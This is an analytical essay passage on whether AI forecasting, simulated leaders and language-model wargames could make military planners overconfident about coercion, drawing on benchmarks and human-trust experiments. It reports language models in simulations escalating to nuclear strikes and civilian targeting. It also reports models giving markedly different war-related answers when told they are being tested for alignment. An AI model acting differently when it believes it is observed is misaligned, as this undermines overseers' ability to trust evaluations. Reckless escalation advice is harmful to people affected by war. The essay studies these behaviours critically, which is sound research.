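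A more serious problem for military use is that ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price for each market question, taken ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price, and that none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests. On a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 50, ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so this does not undermine the comparison between them and AI, but the scores suggest that simple models depend heavily on other forecasters' judgements. A government planning a secret strike has no market price for it. Without a price, Cassi's system and other leading entries, which use search tools, may do much better than the basic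 models, but ForecastBench did not run that comparison.

None of these rankings measures how well calibrated the systems are about coercion in particular. Suppose a system answers 95 routine questions and 5 about threats. On the routine ones, it gives a 10 per cent chance to events that happen 10 per cent of the time. It gives each threat an 80 per cent chance of success, when the true figure is 35 per cent. Its expected Brier score is about 0.107, compared with about 0.097 if it were perfectly calibrated on the threats. An error of 45 percentage points on the questions that matter most to a war planner would barely change the overall score.

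### Conflict and conditional questions

Li and colleagues tested models on the first week of the 2026 war with Iran, which began after the models' training data ended. At each of 11 points in time, the models received only the news published so far and answered questions such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping. The researchers found the models more reliable on economic and logistical matters than on politics involving several governments. The models tended to predict rapid containment at first, then shifted towards predicting a longer war as news arrived.

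The day before the United States and Israel attacked, the models generally judged American strikes likely. But when asked whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy first, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model gave much more weight to reports of progress in the talks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The models disagreed because they weighed the same articles differently. The study relies more on interpreting the models' answers than on scoring their accuracy, and stronger models have appeared since. It still suggests that forecasting conflict is harder than it appears from the overall rankings, especially when forecasters have to tell a bluff from a real intention to act.

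Coercion also requires a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if someone takes a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, but were waiting for a new test to measure the gap.

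A correct forecast of how often adversaries concede after being bombed can still mislead a planner about the effect of bombing. In a hypothetical set of 100 crises, half involve flexible adversaries and half involve stubborn ones. Bombing raises the chance of a concession from 60 to 70 per cent among the flexible and from 10 to 20 per cent among the stubborn. Attackers bomb 10 of the flexible adversaries and 40 of the stubborn ones. Of the 50 they bomb, 15 concede, compared with 25 of the 50 they do not bomb. A forecaster could correctly report that concessions are less common after bombing, even though bombing made every adversary more likely to concede. If attackers instead bombed mostly adversaries that were already about to give in, the forecast would make bombing look more effective than it was.

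Planners need a causal forecast, which compares what the same adversary would do with and without the strikes. Alexander describes a plan to test AI systems on such forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This would show whether a system can reason about causes at all. But real adversaries may hide their intentions in ways that Freeciv players do not, so good results in the game would not show how well AI forecasts concessions.

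### Simulated foreign leaders

Another approach is to simulate the leader who will decide. In January 2025 The New York Times reported that the CIA had developed a chatbot that let analysts talk to simulated versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Such a tool could help analysts prepare questions or find arguments they had missed. Using its answers as forecasts would require them to match what the real leaders later do, and the public does not know how often they have.

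A chatbot built to imitate an adversary's leader, mostly from speeches and interviews, would copy what the leader wants others to believe. If the leader always vows to resist, the chatbot will probably do so too, whether or not the vow is a bluff. Secret intelligence could correct some of this, but the leader's decision also depends on what advisers report at the time, which of them are still alive and what the army will tolerate. Asking the chatbot the same question 100 times would show how much its answers vary, but 90 concessions would not mean the real leader had a 90 per cent chance of conceding.

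A proper test would record the chatbot's probabilities before real decisions, then compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as expecting leaders to do what they did last time. Old crises are a poor substitute because their outcomes may be in the model's training data. Li and colleagues cite research showing that telling a model to disregard an outcome does not reliably stop that outcome from affecting its answers. An agency that follows many leaders could collect hundreds of test questions a year about smaller decisions, such as whether a president will attend a summit. Decisions to give in under bombing would remain rare, so good results on the smaller questions would be encouraging but not conclusive evidence that the chatbot can forecast them.

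### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay treat AI as a technology that makes prediction easier. When something becomes easier to get, whatever people use with it tends to become more valuable. Prediction is useful only together with data and judgment, by which they mean deciding which outcomes matter and how bad each kind of mistake would be. They therefore expect AI to make people more important in war, particularly where data are poor and aims are in dispute, which is usually true of coercion.

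AI has since taken over some work that people once considered judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute values market questions because they often require judgment about new, one-off events, and Cassi's system now does very well on them. But this is skill at predicting from little evidence, which is not what Goldfarb and Lindsay mean by judgment.

Language models can also give opinions about aims, which is a harder challenge to Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. A planner can ask one whether reopening a strait is worth the risk of a wider war and get a detailed, reasonable answer, which a hurried staff might accept. Goldfarb and Lindsay may therefore be right that judgment becomes more valuable but wrong that people will continue to supply it.

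Delegating judgment to a model is riskier than delegating prediction because judgment is much harder to check. Deciding whether to make a threat takes a prediction of how likely it is to succeed and a judgment of how much the concession is worth to the country. A model can supply both. Enough similar cases would eventually show whether its probabilities were too high, but the record of successes and failures would not show whether it had overstated the concession's value.

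## Language models in wargames and crisis simulations

A wargame takes planners through the choices that might lead to an outcome, while a forecast estimates how likely that outcome is. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) quotes the game designer James Dunnigan, who wrote that a wargame lets players "explore what might have been". A good game can reveal a response the staff had not considered, but it cannot show how likely that response is, because the designers chose the players, the scenario and the rules. Language models can now play the same game hundreds of times at little cost, so planners may be tempted to treat the share of runs in which the adversary gives in as the probability that it will.

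Armed forces already want to use models this way. Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes Thunderforge, an American project that began in March 2025. The project is meant to use language models to draft operations plans and software to carry out "automated wargaming of courses of action". If the simulated adversaries yield too easily, planners will expect too much from real strikes.

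### Who decides that the adversary yields

In any wargame, someone has to adjudicate, or decide what each move achieves. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) traces the methods back to the 1820s, when players of the early wargame Kriegsspiel settled each clash with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires relied on their own judgment because the tables were too slow. Modern handbooks distinguish rigid adjudication, which follows fixed rules, from free adjudication, in which the umpire uses judgment, as in the SIGMA games. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the rules but may adjust the result. The wargaming researcher Stephen Downes-Martin calls the adjudicator the dominant player because the adjudicator controls the situation that everyone else responds to.

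An adjudicator can easily build into a wargame the assumption that strikes make an adversary concede. Suppose planners use a game to compare two targeting systems, one that destroys 30 per cent of an adversary's missile launchers in a week and one that destroys 60 per cent. The rulebook sets the chance of a concession at half the share of launchers destroyed. The slower system then produces a concession in 15 per cent of games and the faster one in 30 per cent, and the planners report that faster targeting doubles the chance of success. An umpire who thought the adversary's leadership cared little about launchers might have set the chance at 10 per cent for both systems. Either result would reflect only what the rulebook's author or the umpire already believed.

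Rules can also favour the attacker in less obvious ways. In the exercise that Epstein studied, players state the odds that an action will succeed, and the rulebook converts them into a number to reach on a 20-sided die. Players get a bonus if they list more arguments for success than against it. A player who claims a 60 per cent chance and lists two extra arguments in favour gets a 70 per cent chance. Players' own estimates averaged 58.5 per cent, but their odds under the rules averaged 74.3 per cent, partly because of this bonus. Nobody knows the right odds, so this does not prove that the adjusted odds were too high. But a planning staff could raise its odds in such a game by thinking of more reasons why its plan would work, without learning anything about the adversary.

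Epstein instead tested AI systems as adjudicators. Two models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruled again on 378 actions from nine games, with every die roll kept the same. When the same model judged the same actions twice, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes switched between success and failure under semi-rigid adjudication, and 14 to 16 per cent did under free adjudication. Replacing one model with the other added only about 3 percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. The amount of freedom the judge had therefore mattered more than the choice of model.

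The overall success rate barely reflected these changes. A panel of four models overturned 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the total number of successes rose by only 8. Each model could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 0.56. Disagreement within the panel did not indicate which rulings were fragile either.

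The exercise was about a hacking incident, not a war, and its players followed a script. Its most useful lesson for coercion is that a conclusion can be less stable when it depends on few rulings. One published finding rested on 190 rulings and almost always held when the judge changed. Another rested on 15, and the number of games in which it appeared changed whenever Epstein ran any of the judges a second time. A simulated air campaign may involve hundreds of rulings on whether strikes hit and only one on whether the adversary concedes, which is the question that matters most to a leader. The hit rate could then be very stable from run to run while the answer to that question varies.

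### The 2024 experiments

Early research used language models as players. Rivera and colleagues created eight fictional countries and had one model play all of them for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model, GPT-3.5, summarised the consequences, and each action changed a country's military strength and other qualities according to fixed numbers. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, ran each combination ten times, and scored each day's actions by severity.

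No model had a statistically significant drop in its escalation score in any scenario. GPT-3.5 was the most erratic of the models with safety training. In the scenario that began without a conflict, its average score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and in rare cases GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons. In one run, GPT-3.5 ordered a nuclear attack to remove a rival's arsenal and "establish Red's dominance in the region". This is a prediction about what force will achieve, but the escalation score measures only how violent an action is. A model could score very high while expecting its victims to fight on, so the experiment is evidence of aggression but not of overconfidence in coercion.

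*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts. 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a crisis in which Chinese militia boats surround an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams in the same game. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the more capable models were less like the experts. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon select targets.

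The simulated discussions were worse than the choices. The researchers describe a "farcical harmony", in which players hardly disagreed. Telling a model that all the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. A planner who described a cabinet as more stubborn to see how it would respond might therefore have got roughly the same answer. The game could not show whether any threat worked, because the players' choices in the first move did not affect the second move.

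These models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones would do. The experiments are still useful as a guide to what to measure. Neither experiment compared the models' estimates of how likely a concession was with how often one followed.

### Threats that met with escalation

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) came closer to testing coercion. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score, up to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but showed the models only descriptions of the options, not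 the scores.

Threats usually failed to make the opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included signals and threats as well as attacks. The rate fell to 18 per cent when the action involved using tactical nuclear weapons or went further. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, not even a minor one. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of all choices. Every game had a winner, but no side won because its opponent had decided to concede.

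Someone who practised against these models would expect coercion to fail almost every time. In Sechser's record of real threats between states, targets complied fully 41 per cent of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because most of Sechser's threats were not nuclear and Payne counted only the next move. Giving ground in Payne's games also moved a side closer to losing, whereas real governments often concede something and survive. Still, a simulated adversary that never concedes would make planners less confident in coercion, perhaps less than they should be, whereas critics of military AI usually fear overconfidence.

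If the same models advised an attacker, they could lead it to make the familiar error of underestimating its opponent. Their forecasts of the opponent's next action were fairly accurate on average, with typical errors of 85 to 149 points on the 1,000-point scale. But when they underestimated an opponent, they did so by an average of 135 to 179 points. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint, Gemini tended to expect too little, and Claude had almost no overall bias.

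One of Claude's mistakes closely resembles that of an overconfident leader. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude held most of the disputed territory and wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat "suggests their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude had wrongly concluded from GPT-5.2's earlier restraint that it would also hold back when it was about to lose.

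Deadlines seem to have changed GPT-5.2's results. It lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one, mostly by escalating much further. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The result matters because compellence normally needs a deadline. Planners who had watched GPT-5.2 play only open-ended games would have thought it easy to coerce, and would have been wrong once they issued an ultimatum.

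### How much the answers depend on the question

Larger tests show that models can give different advice on the same crisis. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 expert-written scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. In scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and no model recommended actual use in 2 per cent or more of its answers.

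The researchers asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A planner who asked once would see a reasoned recommendation and have no sign that asking again might contradict it. Asking several times would expose the disagreement, but agreement would not show that the advice was good. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

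The advice also depended on which country the models were advising. Across the models, the share of nuclear recommendations averaged 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test of seven older models on 400 scenarios, found that models often gave more escalatory advice to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. The two tests used different questions, so their results do not contradict each other, but they make it hard to correct for a model's national bias with a simple rule.

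A model's behaviour can also change as a simulated conflict goes on. Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and all three chose some civilian targets. A measure of their tolerance for civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. If a planning tool changed in the same way, its later proposals would shift towards punishing civilians, which historically has seldom made coercion much more effective.

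Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reply that users can control much of this escalation. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the temperature, which sets how random the output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent, and asking it to balance its goals against the risks cut the score by 28 per cent. Adding a short summary of research on escalation changed the score by only 8 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

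Elbaum and Panter's results come from one model and ten runs of each version, but they are good evidence against the claim that models are bound to escalate. They do not address overconfidence. The experiment did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so it cannot show whether the calmer model judged its opponents any better. The instructions could even make coercion look easier than it is. The experiment gave all eight countries the same instructions. If planners gave them to a simulated adversary, it would probably retaliate less, and the planners' strikes would appear to work better. A lower temperature has a similar drawback, since it makes runs agree more closely whether or not they are right.

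### Advice that depends on the odds of success

The most direct evidence about how models use an estimate of success comes from two studies by the political scientist Maxim Chupilkin. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a national leader and rate its willingness to invade from 0 to 100. The five scenarios resembled recent or feared wars, including the invasions of Iraq and Ukraine. Each scenario gave seven facts, and each fact could take one of two values. For example, the chance of quick victory was either at least 70 per cent or at most 30 per cent. This produced 640 versions, and the model answered each one 100 times.

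The average score was 35. A high chance of victory raised it by 22.9 points and high domestic support by 25.6. The costs mattered much less. Wide international condemnation lowered the score by 8.9 points, heavy losses among the invader's troops by 7.6, severe economic damage by 6.5 and many civilian deaths by 5.7. The factors also reinforced each other. A high chance of victory added 30.9 points when the public supported the war, compared with 14.8 when it did not.

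Chupilkin calls the results "remarkably consistent" across models, which seems too strong. Four other models rated one of the scenarios, and a high chance of victory had a smaller effect on three of them than on GPT-4o-mini. A high chance of victory added only 1.6 points to the score from GPT-4o, which hardly ever favoured invasion, and lowered the score from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 7.7 points.

The second study covers more models, and its question is closer to coercion. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models from 13 developers about a full-scale war meant to "compel a change in the other government's policy". The prompt described five factors as low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Every model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then ten more times with an added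 sentence saying that it was being tested for alignment with human values, for a total of 12,800 ratings.

Without the extra sentence, average willingness to start the war was 20.7 out of 100, and the chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models. With it, the average fell to 7.3. All 20 models became less willing, and civilian deaths became the most important factor for 12 of them. The table shows how far each factor moved the ratings, in standard deviations to allow for the narrower range of scores with the sentence.

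| Factor changed from low to high | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian deaths | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military deaths | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The first and third factors made the models favor fighting more, and the others made them favor it less. Civilian deaths became the most influential factor mainly because the chance of success had less influence; the change in the effect of civilian deaths was too small to distinguish from zero. An official who told a model the purpose of a test before running it could therefore underestimate how strongly the model responds to a high chance of success in ordinary use.

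An adviser should consider the chance of success, but the model takes that estimate from someone else, so an inflated estimate can lead it to a bad recommendation. Suppose a concession is worth 100 to a government and the campaign costs 50. If the true chance of success is 35 per cent, the campaign loses 15 on average. If a planning staff enters 70 per cent, the campaign appears to gain 20, and the model can recommend it without making any error in the calculation, even though the government should reject it.

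Chupilkin's 2026 prompt gives a "probability of success" without saying whether success means winning the war or changing the other government's policy. A military staff using similar wording to assess coercion could mistakenly enter its estimate of military success, which is usually higher and easier to support with data. The model would have no way to detect the error.

These scores are not operational advice. The models had no information about the countries and no alternatives to war to compare, and they had to reply with a single number, so they could not question the forecast as they might have in a longer answer. The low average also suggests that most current models tend not to favor starting wars when simply asked. Payne's models escalated readily, but they were already in a crisis and playing to win. Together, the studies give more reason to worry about where an AI adviser's estimates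 come from than about a general tendency to favor war.

### What a thousand runs are worth

A simulation is one likely source of those estimates. Suppose planners run a game 1,000 times and the adversary concedes in 720 runs. The standard formula gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the planners report a 69 to 75 per cent chance of success. This margin accounts for randomness within the simulation but not for the possibility that the simulation is wrong about the adversary.

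Suppose intelligence analysts have two equally plausible accounts of the adversary's leaders. If the first is right, the leaders have a 72 per cent chance of conceding, and if the second is right, 28 per cent. The planners happened to build their simulation on the first, in which the leaders are more flexible. Given what the analysts know, the chance of a concession is 50 per cent, but running the simulation more times will only bring the planners' result closer to 72 per cent.

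Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several people from the same household, whose answers tend to be alike. If the correlation between any two answers is r, then n answers carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The same formula applies to runs of a simulation that share an assumption which may be wrong. In the example, r is about 0.2, because the difference between the two accounts makes up about a fifth of the total variation in outcomes. The 1,000 runs are therefore worth 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2), or about five independent ones. With five independent runs, the margin of error would be roughly 44 percentage points either way.

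| Number of runs | Worth if r = 0.05 | Worth if r = 0.2 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between runs is r, then any number of runs can't provide more information than 1/r independent runs. When r is 0.2, going from 100 runs to 1,000 adds almost no information, although it makes the result look about three times as precise. Jensen and colleagues allow for this kind of correlation in their nuclear benchmark by treating each scenario, rather than each of the 380,000 answers, as the unit of analysis.

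Planners would learn more by varying the assumptions. If they could write 20 independent accounts of the adversary and run each one 50 times, the same 1,000 runs would provide about as much information as 93 independent runs. In practice the accounts would overlap, since the same analysts might write them all, or the same model might play every version of the adversary. Using several models would help only to the extent that their errors differ. If all 20 accounts are built on the assumption that enough damage eventually produces a concession, they could all lead to the same wrong conclusion.

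## How officials take up machine advice

When a planner reports that a simulated adversary conceded in 72 per cent of runs, the effect on an official's judgment depends on how sure the official already was and how much they trust the software. Experiments suggest that officials are too sure of their judgments even without AI, and that military users sometimes trust AI too much and sometimes too little. But these experiments mostly concern finding and striking targets, and none measured whether AI advice changes an official's estimate of how likely an adversary is to yield.

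### Judgment without AI

Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* is still the best evidence on officials' unaided judgment. Fewer than 60 per cent of the statements that officials rated 90 per cent likely were true. The officials were at four military colleges and made about 63,000 estimates between 2015 and 2023, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

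The Brier score shows what this excess certainty costs. An official who says 90 per cent about statements that are true 58 per cent of the time gets an average score of

0.58 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.42 × (0 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.35

That is much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent.

Professional experience seems to have given the officials little protection. The table compares the officials with online workers, who took the same survey as one group of officials, and with volunteers in a large forecasting tournament, who answered different questions.

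| Chance stated | True for officials | True for online workers | True for tournament volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

Officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were considering, a bias towards false positives. In one test, Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100 per cent, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110. A staff that asks how likely an enemy is to concede may therefore get a more hopeful answer than one that asks how likely the enemy is to hold out.

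Officials randomly assigned to two minutes of training, in which they read that earlier participants had been overconfident, had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had no training (lower is better). Nearly all the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. The trained officials still scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question. Each official took only one survey, so how long the effect lasts is unknown.

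Officials take more care over real decisions than over surveys. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. Smaller studies of American intelligence judgments had mixed results. Professional analysts may hedge because their readers punish confident mistakes, so an organisation can apparently correct its members' intuitions, or even overcorrect them. But leaders do not always use the analysts' work. Friedman notes that senior members of the George W. Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq, and relied on an intuition that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

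AI tools often express their advice as numbers, which may itself affect how officials respond. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, found that national security professionals were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, when they received probabilities as numbers instead of words. But when participants estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse. A leader who reads "55 per cent" in a machine's forecast might therefore be more cautious than one who reads "likely", provided the estimate is sound.

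### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output despite knowledge or other evidence that should have raised doubt. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when there is good reason to follow it. Both errors have led to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the computer system on the American cruiser Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors.

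The largest experiment on machine advice in a military setting used members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After answering, participants usually received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

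People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after 20 per cent of AI suggestions. The rate was 25 per cent among those with somewhat more background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their account, complete novices distrust AI, people with slight knowledge trust it too much, and experts trust it about the right amount.

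The results fit that account but do not establish it. These rates combine sensible changes, made when the advice was right, with mistaken ones, made when it was wrong. The experts also changed their answers less often than the novices did. Without knowing how often each group was right, it is hard to justify calling the novices' caution aversion and the experts' caution good judgment.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0 per cent of trials and cadets in 3.9 per cent. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when they described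 it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference to them.

Training may explain the cadets' better results, but so may other differences between the groups. Cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they took the test in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar than when the public took it in 2022. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the armed forces.

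The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust. Each cadet completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with advice. The study counts 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who keeps an answer that the AI has endorsed is not rejecting its advice.

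Better evidence of aversion comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike on the advice of human intelligence officers than on that of an AI system. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

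The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. This could be an improvement, but willingness to approve a strike doesn't show whether the decision is right. Details might help an officer notice a mistake, or they might make a mistaken recommendation more persuasive. A language model can produce a detailed explanation for almost any recommendation, so people who advise leaders on coercion need to know which effect is stronger.

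The Israeli result seems to conflict with reports that operators in Gaza approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. One explanation is that people may be more careful when researchers are watching. But Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders' choice mattered more than any bias in the operators.

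Senior officers' stated trust in AI also depends on what it does. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about imaginary military AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise ones. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes. They were rating a technology that the army used in a large war, not advice about whether to start one, although Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions. Their stated trust may also differ from how they would use the system.

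### Why identifying an aircraft is a different task

Judging whether a government will yield is a different task from identifying an aircraft. Each aircraft had a correct identification, which participants in the easier rounds could check against a guide. But a government may not have decided yet whether to yield, and its leaders have reasons to hide how much they will bear. Horowitz and Kahn describe aircraft identification as work for relatively low-level personnel, not for elites in the White House. Their results and those from West Point are useful evidence about the people who check target lists, but weak evidence about leaders deciding whether to bomb.

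Leaders also usually want a particular answer, whereas nobody in the experiments had much reason to hope that an aircraft was hostile. Suppose a leader gives every coercive plan a 50 per cent chance of success. A perfectly calibrated AI tool gives half of the plans a 15 per cent chance and the other half 55 per cent, so the true average is 35 per cent. Without the tool, the leader is overconfident by 15 percentage points on average. A leader who accepted every forecast would not be overconfident. But one who accepts only the encouraging forecasts will raise the estimate to 55 per cent for half of the plans and keep it at 50 per cent for the rest, and so will be overconfident by 17.5 points on average.

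An accurate tool can make overconfidence worse if leaders accept its encouraging advice and ignore its discouraging advice. General Wheeler ignored a discouraging result when he saw heavy bombing fail in a wargame and still expected it to make Hanoi give in. The aircraft experiments could not detect such selective use, which would look like aversion when a leader rejected the tool's advice and automation bias when the same leader accepted it.

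A tool's good record at one task might also lead people to trust it too much at another. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A commander who has watched software find a thousand real targets may take a forecast of the enemy's collapse more seriously when it appears on the same screen. The cadets' response to the adviser's testing was sensible because the tests concerned the same task. No experiment described here examined whether officers would ask what a system had been tested on before believing its political forecasts.

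### Wargame players and a new weapon

Wargames come closer than the aircraft experiments to the decision to use force. In *Overconfidence in Wargames*, Johnson and colleagues (2006) found that players overestimated how well they would do, and that the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Overconfidence may not have caused the attacks, since an aggressive temperament could produce both.

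*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied how a new technology affects such choices. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with an equally strong rival. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could stop the rival from launching its nuclear weapons. The briefing gave the weapon "a high probability of success", but said that its effect would last for an unknown time and that the team might lose access to the rival's network.

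In the more dangerous of two scenarios, 82 per cent of teams that had the weapon used it when their rival had no equivalent, and 92 per cent used it when both sides had one. Only teams with the weapon used nuclear weapons. Of these teams, 21 per cent did so when their rival lacked the weapon and 11 per cent when their rival had it. The weapon was so attractive that just over 30 per cent of teams without it included it in their plans anyway.

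Schneider and colleagues conclude that players were overconfident. The high rate of use is weak evidence for this, because the briefing had said the weapon would probably work. The game was also not adjudicated, so nobody learned whether the plans would have succeeded. Teams that faced an enemy cyber weapon tended to be more restrained, in some cases because they doubted their own nuclear forces would still function. Players who simply believed the briefing would also have acted this way. The teams that relied on a weapon they did not have are more convincing evidence of overconfidence, since no briefing had told them it would work.

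Some plans also treated disabling a system as a step towards political surrender. One team intended to use the cyber weapon, destroy the rival's nuclear weapons with conventional attacks, retake the lost territory and "compel Other Country to surrender". The briefing had given a good chance of interrupting nuclear launches, but it did not cover what the rival's government would do next.

In *Neither Pandora’s box nor a panacea*, Schneider argues that AI invites the same kind of error. Schneider thinks people are most likely to overestimate a technology when they have no good options or when it supports something they already want to do. Schneider recalls that the cyber players, on the brink of nuclear war, "wished away the uncertainty" about the weapon. Those who knew little about nuclear strategy were especially inclined to use it. AI could add to the problem because developers design many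 AI agents to inspire confidence, and the agents understate the uncertainty of their recommendations. Schneider therefore worries that new leaders without much military experience may be too ready to believe an AI assessment that victory will be easy.

This argument is stronger for AI that promises a military advantage than for AI that gives advice. Like the cyber weapon, faster targeting could appeal to a desperate cabinet because it seems to offer a way out. A forecasting tool may instead predict that there is no way out, and the cabinet might then stop consulting it. Schneider also cites experiments in which inexperienced teachers and investors were overconfident with AI. Those settings are very different from war, and the Israeli soldiers' reluctance to approve strikes on an AI system's recommendation alone suggests the opposite.

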